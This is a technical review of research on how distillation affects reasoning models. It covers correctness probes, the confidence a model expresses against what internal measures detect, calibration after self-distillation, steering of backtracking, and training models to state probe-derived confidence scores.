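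The best-supported explanation is that distilled models write text that makes correctness easier to detect. A chat model's hidden states came to resemble a distilled model's when it read the distilled model's reasoning. Wu and colleagues found a usable correctness signal in students that were reading DeepSeek-R1's traces instead of their own. In long traces, the model that writes them also repeats and checks its answers, which gives a probe more evidence whatever model processes the text. Together with the larger training set, this could account for much, or perhaps all, of the gap between R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

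Amplification is the hardest of the three to assess. The medical student model shows no sign of it, but that study concerns a second, milder round of distillation. The results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B are mixed, and the probe in that study predicted the answer to the question instead of the model's success. Nothing found so far rules out an increase in AUROC of a few hundredths on identical text. The uncertainty in most of these studies is at least that large, so detecting such an increase would take hundreds of questions with both right and wrong attempts.

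## How distillation changes the confidence a model shows

A distilled model learns how certain to sound from text that another model wrote. Suppose a teacher has memorised a theorem and writes "clearly, the group is cyclic". Training on this text makes the student more likely to write "clearly" in similar places. The loss doesn't measure whether the student knows the theorem, so the student may write "clearly" even when it is guessing.

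DeepSeek's filtering could widen this mismatch. DeepSeek kept only reasoning samples with correct answers, so every confident final statement in them is true. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B learned from that text but solves fewer than a third of AIME 2024 problems. If it ends its own solutions in the same tone, most of those endings on AIME are confident and false. But the traces also contain many expressions of doubt, such as "wait", and a student that copies these mechanically could sound too hesitant instead.

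### One model with and without the solution

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, tested how seeing a correct solution affects the doubt a single model expresses. They chose 100 problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved in one to four of eight attempts. They then had the model answer each problem with and without a correct solution in the prompt, and counted how often it used ten words that suggest doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps".

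| Prompt | Correct | Tokens | Doubt words | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Question and solution, without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Question and solution, with its reasoning trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

When given the full solution, the model wrote short, confident answers. In the middle row, accuracy rose from 30% to 78%, but the model expressed doubt almost as often as before. So even within one model, the amount of doubt in the text can be a poor guide to how likely the answer is to be right.

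Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct responses. When the model had written those responses without help, its AIME 2024 accuracy fell slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%. When it had been given the full solution while writing them, its accuracy fell to 20.2% on AIME 2024 and from 92.2% to 65.5% on MATH-500. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a confident style that depended on information it no longer had, and had lost the expressions of doubt that help it catch mistakes.

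Length could also explain the result, because the guided responses were about a sixth as long and may have taught the model to stop too soon. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) tried to isolate the effect of doubt by telling two models not to express any, then fine-tuning each on 800 of the resulting correct traces. AIME 2024 accuracy fell from 13.3% to 6.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 16.7% to 3.3% for Qwen3-8B-Base. The test has only 30 problems, so these drops amount to two and four problems and add little evidence.

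A student can also learn to write traces as long as its teacher's without learning to write longer ones for harder problems. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared trace length with the time people took to solve the same problems. Over six reasoning tasks, the average correlation was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.34 for the six R1-Distill models and 0.53 for instruction-tuned models of the same sizes. The students' traces were about as long as the teacher's overall, but the longer ones came on different questions. Human solving time is an imperfect measure of difficulty for a small model, which may struggle with problems that people find easy. Comparing each student's trace lengths with its own error rates would be more informative.

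### DeepSeek-R1 and an 8B student

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of a teacher's and a student's confidence. The student is DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek made by training the base version of Qwen3-8B on traces from an updated DeepSeek-R1. The researchers split each trace into steps and gave every step two scores between 0 and 1.

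The first score, decisiveness (D), is a rating by Gemini 2.5 Flash of how assertive the wording sounds. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with people's ratings on short hedged statements and 0.63 on longer passages. The second score, internal confidence (C), comes from one of three measures:

| Measure | What it computes |
|---|---|
| DeepConf | How strongly the model favours one next token over its closest alternatives |
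| RCC | The probabilities of the tokens in a step, filtered by how similar their hidden states are to those of the previous step, then blended with confidence in earlier steps |
| Sampling consistency | The share of ten fresh continuations from the same point that a small judge model finds consistent with the step |

The faithfulness of a step is then

F = 1 − |D − C|

which is 1 when the wording matches the internal measure exactly. To score a whole dataset, Gani and colleagues group traces by confidence and give more weight to groups that span a wider range, so that the most common confidence level doesn't dominate.

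| Dataset | Accuracy | Decisiveness | DeepConf | RCC | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.628 | 0.834 | 0.909 | 0.763 | 0.734 |
| LegalBench (legal reasoning) | 0.762 | 0.666 | 0.674 | 0.699 | 0.746 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 0.639 | 0.666 | 0.680 | 0.720 | 0.612 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 0.404 | 0.741 | 0.843 | 0.753 | 0.663 |
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 0.063 | 0.680 | 0.726 | 0.714 | 0.653 |

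*Average scores for the 8B student.*

The student sounds slightly more decisive on HLE, where it gets 6% of the questions right, than on LegalBench, where it gets 76% right. QwQ-32B's wording is more cautious on HLE, with a decisiveness of 0.545 and an accuracy of 11%. Decisiveness is an average over steps, though, and a trace that ends in a wrong answer can still contain steps that are rightly assertive. Some of the student's failures may also be unfinished traces, because many of its traces on the hardest datasets ended near the limit of about 20,000 tokens.

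Gani and colleagues compared the student with DeepSeek-R1 and with Qwen3-8B, using DeepConf as the internal measure:

| Compared with | Dataset | Faithfulness of the other model | Faithfulness of the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | HLE | 0.736 | 0.785 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SuperGPQA | 0.769 | 0.766 |
| Qwen3-8B | HLE | 0.546 | 0.785 |
| Qwen3-8B | LegalBench | 0.586 | 0.793 |

DeepSeek-R1 answers more questions correctly than its student, but its wording is less decisive and its DeepConf scores are lower on both datasets. The faithfulness scores on SuperGPQA don't reflect this difference in confidence, because they depend only on the distance between D and C, and the teacher is lower on both. The larger model may not be the student's exact teacher, since Gani and colleagues call it DeepSeek-R1 without the 0528 version number.

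Qwen3-8B has very high DeepConf scores but much less decisive wording, so its faithfulness is low. Gani and colleagues infer that distillation made DeepSeek's student model sound more confident while lowering its token-level confidence. But DeepSeek trained the student from the same base model that Alibaba used for Qwen3-8B, not from Qwen3-8B itself, which is also distilled. The comparison is therefore between two distillation recipes and does not show what distillation did to either model.

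The same study does include a before-and-after comparison, but in it the models sounded less decisive after distillation. It uses versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on long traces from DeepSeek-R1. On SuperGPQA, decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46 for Llama and from 0.96 to 0.58 for Qwen. On AIME, it fell by 0.16 and 0.22, respectively. RCC confidence changed by less than 0.05 in all four cases. Both models had picked up the hesitation and self-questioning typical of DeepSeek-R1's traces, with little sign that they had become less confident internally. This is good evidence that tone can change independently of what these measures detect, although the tone these models copied was doubtful rather than confident.

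### What the internal measures leave out

None of the three measures is a correctness probe, because none is trained on answers labelled right or wrong. RCC reads hidden states, but only to weight each token's probability. A model that copies a false equation from one line to the next could have high confidence on all three, even if a trained probe could detect the error. The low faithfulness scores therefore do not show that models misreport the correctness signal described in earlier sections.

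The measures also disagree. QwQ-32B is more confident than the 8B student on average by RCC (0.81 against 0.73) but less confident by DeepConf (0.69 against 0.77). Across all the models, the rank correlation between a step's decisiveness and its internal confidence was 0.45 for DeepConf, 0.21 for RCC and 0.16 for sampling consistency. On one story question, QwQ-32B gave a wrong answer after three steps, with a sampling consistency of 1.0. The student reached the right answer after 147 steps, with a sampling consistency of 0.54. In that case, QwQ-32B's sampling consistency seems to have been high because its argument was short and repeatable, even though its answer was wrong.

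The scale of DeepConf is also partly arbitrary. For each token it computes

C = −(1/5) Σ log P_j / 8, capped at 1

where P_j are the probabilities of the five likeliest next tokens. When one token is nearly certain, the other four are very improbable, which makes C large. If all five have a probability of 0.2, C is 0.20. If one has 0.99 and the others 0.0025 each, C is 0.60. Gani and colleagues chose the divisor of 8 to fit the range of values they observed. A different divisor would move every C up or down while leaving decisiveness unchanged, so "the wording matches the confidence" partly depends on that choice. Differences between models on the same scale are more informative, though even their faithfulness scores could change order with another divisor.

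Results are more encouraging when researchers ask models to state their confidence in the final answer. *Thinking Out Loud* finds that fine-tuning on reasoning traces can improve the calibration of these statements. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) finds that reasoning models were better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. These results are compatible with Gani and colleagues' findings. A model can produce hesitant language throughout a trace and still give a reasonable confidence estimate at the end, perhaps because the trace contains evidence about how well the attempt went.

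### A teacher that has seen the answer

In on-policy distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher's next-token probabilities on the student's own responses. *Calibrating Teacher--Student Discrepancy for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives Qwen3 as an example. The usual form needs a larger teacher, while in self-distillation the teacher is the same model with extra information, such as a reference solution (Robert and Qader, 2026, *One Symptom, Three Levers*). Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied self-distillation in *The Illusion of Certainty*, though they call it on-policy distillation.

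In their experiments, each response ends with a statement such as "Confidence: 0.85", and the student learns to match the teacher on those tokens as well as on the reasoning. The teacher has seen a demonstration, a solution or feedback, so it favours a number near 1. Let μ(x) be the student's chance of answering question x correctly, and μ_T(x, z) the chance when the model also sees the extra information z. If z helps on average, then

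average of μ_T(x, z) over z > μ(x)

Suppose the student answers a question correctly 40% of the time on its own and 95% of the time when it can see the solution. A confidence of 0.95 would be accurate for the teacher, which sees the solution, but a student that copies that confidence would still be wrong 60% of the time. The student cannot correct for this from the question alone, because the teacher's confidence depends on the solution.

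Zhang, Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on science questions and tool use. The table gives results for self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) alone and with their remedy, calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD).

| Model and task | Accuracy (%), before / SDFT / CaOPD | Mean stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 31.0 / 49.1 / 50.0 | 0.90 / 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.59 / 0.49 / 0.27 |
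| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 64.7 / 67.6 / 70.6 | 0.97 / 1.00 / 0.70 | 0.32 / 0.32 / 0.23 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 33.8 / 45.2 / 44.8 | 0.83 / 0.88 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.43 / 0.18 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 54.4 / 67.6 / 72.1 | 0.91 / 0.98 / 0.89 | 0.37 / 0.30 / 0.18 |

SDFT raised both accuracy and stated confidence in all four rows. Accuracy rose more, so the gap between them narrowed in each row, from 59 to 48 percentage points for Qwen3-8B on science. ECE also fell in every row, slightly in some and clearly in others. These figures don't support the claim by Zhang, Peng and colleagues that distillation made overconfidence worse. The models were severely overconfident both before and after this training.

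There is better evidence that stated confidence can become less informative after distillation. Before SDFT, Qwen3-8B stated strictly higher confidence in the right answer than in the wrong one in 40% of right–wrong pairs on tool use. After SDFT it did so in 8.5%, presumably because it stated nearly the same confidence every time. Even this effect was inconsistent, since the same measure improved in two of the four rows.

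CaOPD changes only the confidence target in training. The student attempts each question several times, and a program checks the answers. If three of eight attempts succeed, the training text gives a confidence of 0.375 in both the student's response and the teacher's extra information. This kept the gains in accuracy and lowered ECE in every row, though it left Qwen3-8B 12 points underconfident on science. These results fit the proposed cause, because the new target reflects what the student can do without help.

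Copying a teacher's certainty may reduce accuracy more in long mathematical reasoning. When Kim and colleagues applied a related self-distillation method to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with full solutions as the extra information, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it slightly. They suggest that expressing doubt matters most on varied and unfamiliar problems, where the model has to notice when an approach is failing.

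These experiments only partly apply to standard distillation. A larger teacher also has information that its student lacks, so the same argument about mismatched certainty should hold. But on-policy feedback from such a teacher could also train the student to express doubt after its own mistakes. If the student writes a false equation, a teacher that can detect the error may give "wait" a high probability at that point. None of these studies tests whether the small Qwen3 models, which received such feedback, learned to do this.

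### Learning from wrong answers

If correct traces teach a student to tell right from wrong, traces with wrong answers should train it much less well. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* tested how the two kinds of trace affect accuracy. The researchers had Qwen3-4B, with its long reasoning mode switched off, attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each. They then fine-tuned separate copies of several models on the 22,222 traces with correct answers and the 25,778 with wrong ones.

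On five mathematics benchmarks, the students trained on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct answers, and 94.7% of their improvement over the starting models. On general knowledge, science and coding tests, the two groups' averages were mostly within about a point of each other. Under the standard loss, Qwen3-4B-Base improved by 21.5 points on the problems for which it had seen only wrong answers, compared with 23.3 points for the copy trained on correct ones, so it hadn't simply memorised the errors.

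The two sets were not matched for difficulty, so the wrong traces probably came from harder problems on average, and training on those problems might have offset some of the harm from the errors. The traces also came from a small model answering without its long reasoning mode, and may contain less self-correction than DeepSeek-R1's. Even so, the gap is small enough to suggest that students mainly learn how to structure their reasoning, as the researchers argue.

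A student probably learns little from such traces about when it is right, though this is an inference rather than a finding of the study. The standard loss rewards predicting the next token in the same way whether the trace leads to a right answer or a wrong one, so the student is trained to reproduce a confident ending even when the derivation before it has failed. A student that sees only one kind of trace also cannot compare the two. Students trained on wrong answers still became more accurate, so much of what lets them favour right answers was probably already present in the starting model.

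This inference is limited because a trace with a wrong final answer can still contain a mistake that the model detected and fixed, so students could learn some error detection from either set of traces. Two equally accurate students can also differ in how well they detect their own errors. Researchers could test for this difference by asking both groups of students to state their confidence on the same questions, then training correctness probes on both groups' activations as they process the same traces. If the students trained on correct answers did no better on either test, DeepSeek's filtering would be an unlikely source of the R1-Distill models' correctness signal.

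## Whether the model uses the signal or can learn to state it

An operator could use a reliable probe to stop a model once it has the right answer. Zhang and colleagues tried this with their MATH probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They went through each trace's intermediate answers in order, stopped at the first one whose estimated probability of being right exceeded a threshold, and returned that answer.

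| Rule | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never stop early | 88.6% | none |
| Stop above 0.9 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Stop above 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

At a threshold of 0.85, the loss is about two of the 500 test problems. At 0.8, accuracy was 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% for a rule that stops every trace after the same number of answers and uses a similar number of tokens.

That fixed rule is a weak baseline because it treats easy and hard problems alike. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, counted the answers in 3,025 finished traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. In 87.6% of them, the model proposed only one distinct answer, which it stated 4.7 times on average. Stopping early would do no harm in most such traces, so a stopping rule mainly has to recognise the exceptions. A rule that uses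 only the text, such as stopping once the same answer has appeared twice, might do this nearly as well as the probe, but Zhang and colleagues did not test one.

The thresholds also depend on the dataset. On AIME problems, the same MATH probe has a calibration error of 0.28, so a score of 0.85 no longer means an 85% chance of being right. The test capped traces at 10,000 tokens. When Nwadike and colleagues ran R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2025, 56.7% of its traces were longer than that.

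### Readable information and usable information

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode correctness but fail to exploit it. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that someone with a trained probe can stop the model sooner. The probe learned which of thousands of directions in the model's hidden states goes with being right from labels that Gemini made using the correct answers. The distilled model had no such labels for its own attempts, so the probe's success doesn't show that the model had the information and failed to act on it.

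Continuing to reason is also poor evidence that a model is ignoring a signal. DeepSeek trained the students to reproduce traces full of repeated checks, without penalising length. A student could use an estimate of correctness, for instance to choose what to check next, and still write several more confirmations because its training traces contained them.

The choice of layer also matters, because later tokens draw on the hidden states that enter each layer, while the last layer's output is used only to choose the next token. Anything the probe finds in that output can affect later reasoning only through the choice of token, unless earlier layers also contain it. Nwadike and colleagues criticise the focus on the last layer for a similar reason, and point out that Zhang and colleagues never altered the hidden states to see what would happen.

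### Steering towards right answers

The usual way to alter these states is steering, which pushes them along a chosen direction. Cox and colleagues used it to flip yes-or-no answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested whether steering could make the looped model Ouro-RLTT answer correctly more often. It tried seven ways of choosing a direction, including the probe's own weights, the difference between the average states of successful and unsuccessful answers, and small adapters trained for the purpose. The outputs changed, but none of the seven consistently raised success. One adapter received more reward during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks. The tests were small, and the directions came from older probes rather than the one that predicted correctness in the first 48 tokens.

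Yuan and colleagues found a similar result with two ordinary models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They subtracted the part of the state along their probe's error direction. Accuracy changed by −6 to +4 percentage points, and even with 200 problems most such changes could be chance. They also mixed in states from successful traces, which they regard as the strongest causal test. With an equal mix, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 65% to zero. But a state from another trace differs in far more than correctness, including which word should come next, so garbled output is weak evidence about the error signal in particular.

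They extend their conclusion to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and write that reinforcement learning does not make the signal usable. However, they report probe results but no interventions for that model, and DeepSeek trained it without reinforcement learning.

Nwadike and colleagues ran the broadest search of steering settings, in their three-million-parameter puzzle model. They varied the layer, component, token position and steering strength, and included vectors optimised directly to make a correct final answer more likely. One of their better settings for those vectors corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 3 correct ones wrong. Steering did change how long the traces were and how often the model backtracked, but its effects were not consistently useful.

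Steering has also produced positive results. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) learned separate directions for successive phases of reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and applied each during its phase. Accuracy rose from 79.3% to 84.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 47.3% on MATH. On GSM8K, steering corrected 38.7% of the wrong answers and made 3.3% of the right ones wrong. Steering was often most effective in the early phases. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) found that the states of right and wrong solutions follow similar paths at first and separate in the late steps. According to Kirin, steering along those paths brought gains on long problems. However, a direction can raise accuracy by making a model work more carefully, even if it doesn't represent the model's own estimate of whether it is right.

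All of these experiments measure accuracy, which is a poor test of whether a model uses a correctness signal. Yuan and colleagues compare the signal to a thermometer, which can detect a fever but can't cure it. But a thermometer reading can also control behaviour, as in a thermostat, where warming the sensor switches off the boiler without heating the house. Similarly, if an estimate of correctness controlled whether a model kept checking, raising that estimate after a wrong answer should make the model stop there, and accuracy could fall. A better test would measure what the model does after the estimate is changed, such as whether it keeps checking.

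### Steering the decision to check again

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured that behaviour in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B on CountDown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. After each attempt, the model writes whether the result matches the target. A linear probe on the state just before this verdict separated the two cases with over 90% accuracy in most layers. Adding the probe's directions could make the model claim success when it had no solution, or reject a correct one.

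They also found part of the mechanism. Attention heads let one token draw on earlier ones, and 33 of the model's 576 heads put at least a tenth of their attention on the target number when a correct solution appeared. Switching off those heads stopped the model from recognising its solutions, so the information does control the verdict in this model. Switching off as few as three heads could be enough.

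Verification is unusually easy in CountDown because the target is in the prompt and the model only has to compare two visible numbers. Lee and colleagues found similar components in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, but interfering with them mostly had a partial effect, and the model corrected itself afterwards. A general reasoning model may have several ways to do the same check.

Informal, preliminary experiments on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B suggest the same thing. The experimenter changed a number in unfinished MATH traces and averaged the difference between the original and altered states at layer 20. The resulting direction strongly affected whether the model wrote words such as "wait". Keeping the state's value along this direction high could make the model correct mistakes that weren't there, and keeping it low could make the model ignore real ones. The direction was sometimes active on mistakes the model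 never corrected, which would suggest that it tracks errors rather than the act of correcting them. But the experimenter kept only altered traces to which the model already reacted strongly, and did not measure how often the direction was inactive on errors or active on correct steps.

The most thorough test on a distilled model is by Cheng and colleagues, who studied R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, Qwen3-32B and Olmo 3 32B. Each time a trace proposed an answer, they added a sentence asking for the model's confidence on a scale from 0 to 9. They computed a confidence direction by subtracting the model's average internal state for low-confidence answers from its average for high-confidence ones. For comparison, they computed a commitment direction from the difference between final answers and answers the model later reconsidered. They applied each direction at the last token of a proposed answer to test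 its effect on backtracking, and at the last token of the added sentence to test its effect on stated confidence.

| Change in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Confidence direction | Commitment direction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a word such as "wait" next, positive push | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| The same, negative push | +0.40 | +0.43 |
| Stated confidence (0–9), positive push | +0.89 | +0.27 |
| The same, negative push | −5.20 | −0.29 |

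Cheng and colleagues derived the confidence direction from stated confidence numbers, but it controls backtracking almost as well as the commitment direction, which was built for that purpose. The commitment direction hardly changes stated confidence. When they kept steering after the distilled model had proposed an answer partway through its trace, it proposed about 4.4 fewer further answers with a positive push and 3.3 more with a negative one. A weak push from the start of the trace shortened its responses by 20% and lowered average accuracy by 1.2 percentage points.

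This shows that a state related to confidence can influence whether a distilled model checks again, but not that it normally does. Without steering, the state's position along the confidence direction correlated with whether the model committed to its answer in Qwen3-32B (0.64) and Olmo 3 (0.49), but not in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (0.00). The position correlated with the probability of a backtracking word in all three models, so the result for the distilled model is hard to interpret. Cheng and colleagues raise the possibility that reinforcement learning strengthens the link. Testing this would require comparing a single model before and after such training.

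The direction also tracks confidence rather than correctness, so a model may recheck an answer because it would state low confidence in it, whether or not the answer is wrong. A closer test would fit a direction to right and wrong intermediate answers in an R1-Distill model, apply it just after an answer, and compare how much the model rechecks with how much it rechecks when random directions are applied at the same strength.

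A failure in such a test would need careful interpretation, because fixed steering may work less well in distilled models. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar tried to steer two related models with a probe direction for cognitive biases such as neglecting base rates. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate of biased answers ranged from 31% to 69% depending on the steering applied. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it moved by at most 5 points, with no steady trend, although a probe could still read the bias from the model's states. One possible reason is that a long trace gives the distilled model time to recover.

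### A reward for separating good prefixes from bad ones

Kirin's best guess about the failed steering is that nothing in training tied the probed directions to outcomes. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, brought a probe into the training of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They cut each trace at several points and, at each cut, made the model answer several times. The share of right answers, Y, estimates how promising the reasoning is up to that point. A small probe on the last layer outputs a confidence C for the same prefix and learns to match Y. The reward for the whole trace is

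R = ±1 + λ × (average C where Y ≥ ½ − average C where Y < ½)

The first term is +1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one. The second, which Wang and colleagues call the margin, has a weight λ of 0.1 in their main comparisons. Suppose four prefixes have success rates of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, and the probe scores them 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The margin is the average score of the last two minus that of the first two, or 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45, so a trace with a right answer earns 1 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 1.045.

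An empty group counts as zero. If all the prefixes are promising and the probe gives each of them 0.9, the margin is therefore 0.9, twice as large as in the example, even though there is no other group to separate them from. The reward therefore also favours traces that are promising from the start.

Wang and colleagues compared their method, RLCM, with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers, and RLCR, which also rewards the model for stating an accurate confidence.

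| Training of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Source of confidence | Accuracy, five mathematics benchmarks | ECE, same benchmarks | ECE, AIME 2024 | ECE, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Probe | 54.3% | 0.101 | 0.095 | 0.132 |
| GRPO | Probe | 62.1% | 0.130 | 0.108 | 0.203 |
| RLCR | Stated | 61.0% | 0.189 | 0.243 | 0.065 |
| RLCM | Probe | 61.8% | 0.091 | 0.061 | 0.133 |

RLCM kept nearly all of GRPO's accuracy gain without making calibration worse, as GRPO did. It improved on the untrained model by only 0.010 on average. Stated confidence was the best calibrated of the four on MATH-500, although Wang and colleagues regard it as insufficient.

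RLCM may also improve the probe's ranking of answers, which ECE doesn't measure, though the evidence is indirect. Wang and colleagues sampled several answers per question and weighted the votes by the probe's confidence. This raised the RLCM-trained model's accuracy from 73.3% under simple majority voting to 74.8%, while the GRPO-trained model's accuracy rose only from 71.9% to 72.3%.

This training may make a model easier to read without giving it any access to the signal. The model never states the confidence that the probe reads. The probe's gradients update only the probe, so the model changes only because some of its traces earn more reward than others. It could earn that reward by writing text in which good and bad reasoning are easier to tell apart, which might help an outside reader as much as it helps the probe.

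### Stated confidence against probe confidence

Someone who sees only the model's text can't use a probe, so it matters how much worse the model's stated confidence is. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two on factual questions for Qwen3-14B, which is distilled, and Ministral-3-8B, another open reasoning model. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks ten times, usually stating a confidence from 1 to 100 with its answer. Qwen3-14B gave no usable number in 2% to 28% of its responses, depending on the benchmark, and the scores for stated confidence exclude those responses. The researchers trained the linear probe on the hidden state between the reasoning and the answer, using 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, and applied it unchanged to the other three benchmarks.

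| Benchmark | Accuracy of Qwen3-14B | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

Across both models and all four benchmarks, the probe's calibration error was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the models' stated confidence. On SimpleQA, Qwen3-14B was right about one time in fifteen but stated an average confidence of roughly 70%.

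Part of this gap arises because the probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the stated numbers used none. When Xi and colleagues used TriviaQA labels to rescale the stated numbers, their ECE on new TriviaQA questions dropped to 0.013, slightly better than the probe's. On the other three benchmarks, though, the rescaled numbers still had an average ECE of 0.274, compared with 0.056 for the probe. The probe also ranks better, with an AUROC of 0.913 against 0.812 on EntityQuestions, and rescaling the stated numbers can't improve their ranking if it keeps them in the same order.

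The probe mostly detects which questions the model can answer. Its AUROC for telling right from wrong attempts at the same question was only 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B, so choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as taking a majority vote. Yuan and colleagues' probe did worse at choosing answers on mathematics. With 12 attempts per problem from Qwen2.5-3B, picking the attempt with the highest probe score gave 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for majority voting. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems.

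The gap between probes and stated confidence seems to be smaller in mathematics, at least in models that don't write long traces. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared the two in five instruction-tuned models, before and after the model answered. After the answer, the best probes had a lower ECE than stated confidence by 0.17 on factual questions and 0.18 on logic, but by only 0.06 on mathematics, where their AUROC was 0.07 higher. But Yuan and colleagues found a much wider gap for Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.95 for the probe and 0.67 for stated confidence. The model's stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 when it was wrong and 4.87 when it was right.

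### Training a model to state the probe's score

Xi and colleagues then taught models to state the probe's estimate themselves. Their method replaces the confidence numbers in a model's own responses and uses the edited responses as training text:

1. The reasoning model answers each TriviaQA training question 20 times. A complete response contains reasoning, an answer and a stated confidence.
2. The probe reads the state just before each answer and outputs a probability p. The new confidence is 100p, rounded to a whole number and kept between 1 and 100.
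3. The new number replaces the stated one at the end of the response and anywhere it appears in the reasoning. All other text stays the same, including wrong answers.
4. For each question, a filter goes through the responses, starting with those whose probe scores are closest to the question's average. It discards any with several or conflicting confidence numbers. A separate language model rates how well the wording of the rest fits the new number, and the first response with a top rating joins the training set.
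5. The base model of the same family trains on 10,000 of these responses. For Qwen, the loss gives extra weight to the tokens of the final confidence.

In one example, the question is which UK city was the first European City of Culture. Qwen3-14B answered York with a confidence of 85, but the right answer is Glasgow. The probe gave this response 0.665, so the training text has York with a confidence of 66. The student thus learns to give the same wrong answer with a lower stated confidence.

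After training, the student states its confidence without any probe. The table compares several versions of the procedure for Qwen3-14B.

| Source of the stated confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other three benchmarks | AUROC, other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Original model, rescaled on TriviaQA | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Student trained on unchanged numbers | 0.159 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
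| Student trained on the question's success rate | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Student trained on the probe's score | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Student trained on the question's average probe score | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

A student trained on unchanged responses stayed almost as overconfident as the original model, so nearly all of the improvement came from replacing the numbers. Accuracy on the three other benchmarks rose only from 25.8% to 27.9%, and it rose by a similar amount without the replacement. For Ministral-3-8B, the out-of-domain ECE fell from 0.634 to 0.140 with the probe's score and to 0.089 with the average score.

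The probe's scores make better training targets than the success rate, which is surprising because the success rate is the more accurate estimate of how often the model gets each question right. Xi and colleagues investigated why by training two students on hybrid targets. Targets that combined the probe's ranking of the training examples with the success rates' spread of values gave an out-of-domain ECE of 0.145, while targets that combined the success rates' ranking with the probe's spread gave 0.233. The ranking therefore matters more than the spread. Xi and colleagues suggest that the student can learn the probe's ranking because it reflects what the model's states encode, while a measured success rate also contains variation that the student can only memorise question by question.

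### What the learned number depends on

The student could still have self-knowledge even though the probe's labels come from outside it. People also learn from feedback how much to trust a feeling of certainty. Whether the student has self-knowledge depends on whether the number it states after training relies on something in the student that an observer of the text would lack.

Some evidence suggests that what the student learns depends largely on the question. The student trained on each question's average score did slightly better than the one trained on scores for individual responses. But the two sets of scores were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.987 for Qwen, partly because the filter tends to keep responses close to the average. A student could learn these scores by recognising that a question concerns an obscure person or a rare kind of fact. This ability would be useful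 to anyone relying on its answers, but another model could learn it from the same questions.

The results on repeated mistakes fit this account. Xi and colleagues repeated the experiment with multiple-choice questions, asking each one with the options in four different orders. When Qwen3-14B gave the same wrong answer every time, its confidence stayed high whichever source supplied it. The probe itself averaged 0.67, so a student that learns from it also learns to be overconfident on these mistakes.

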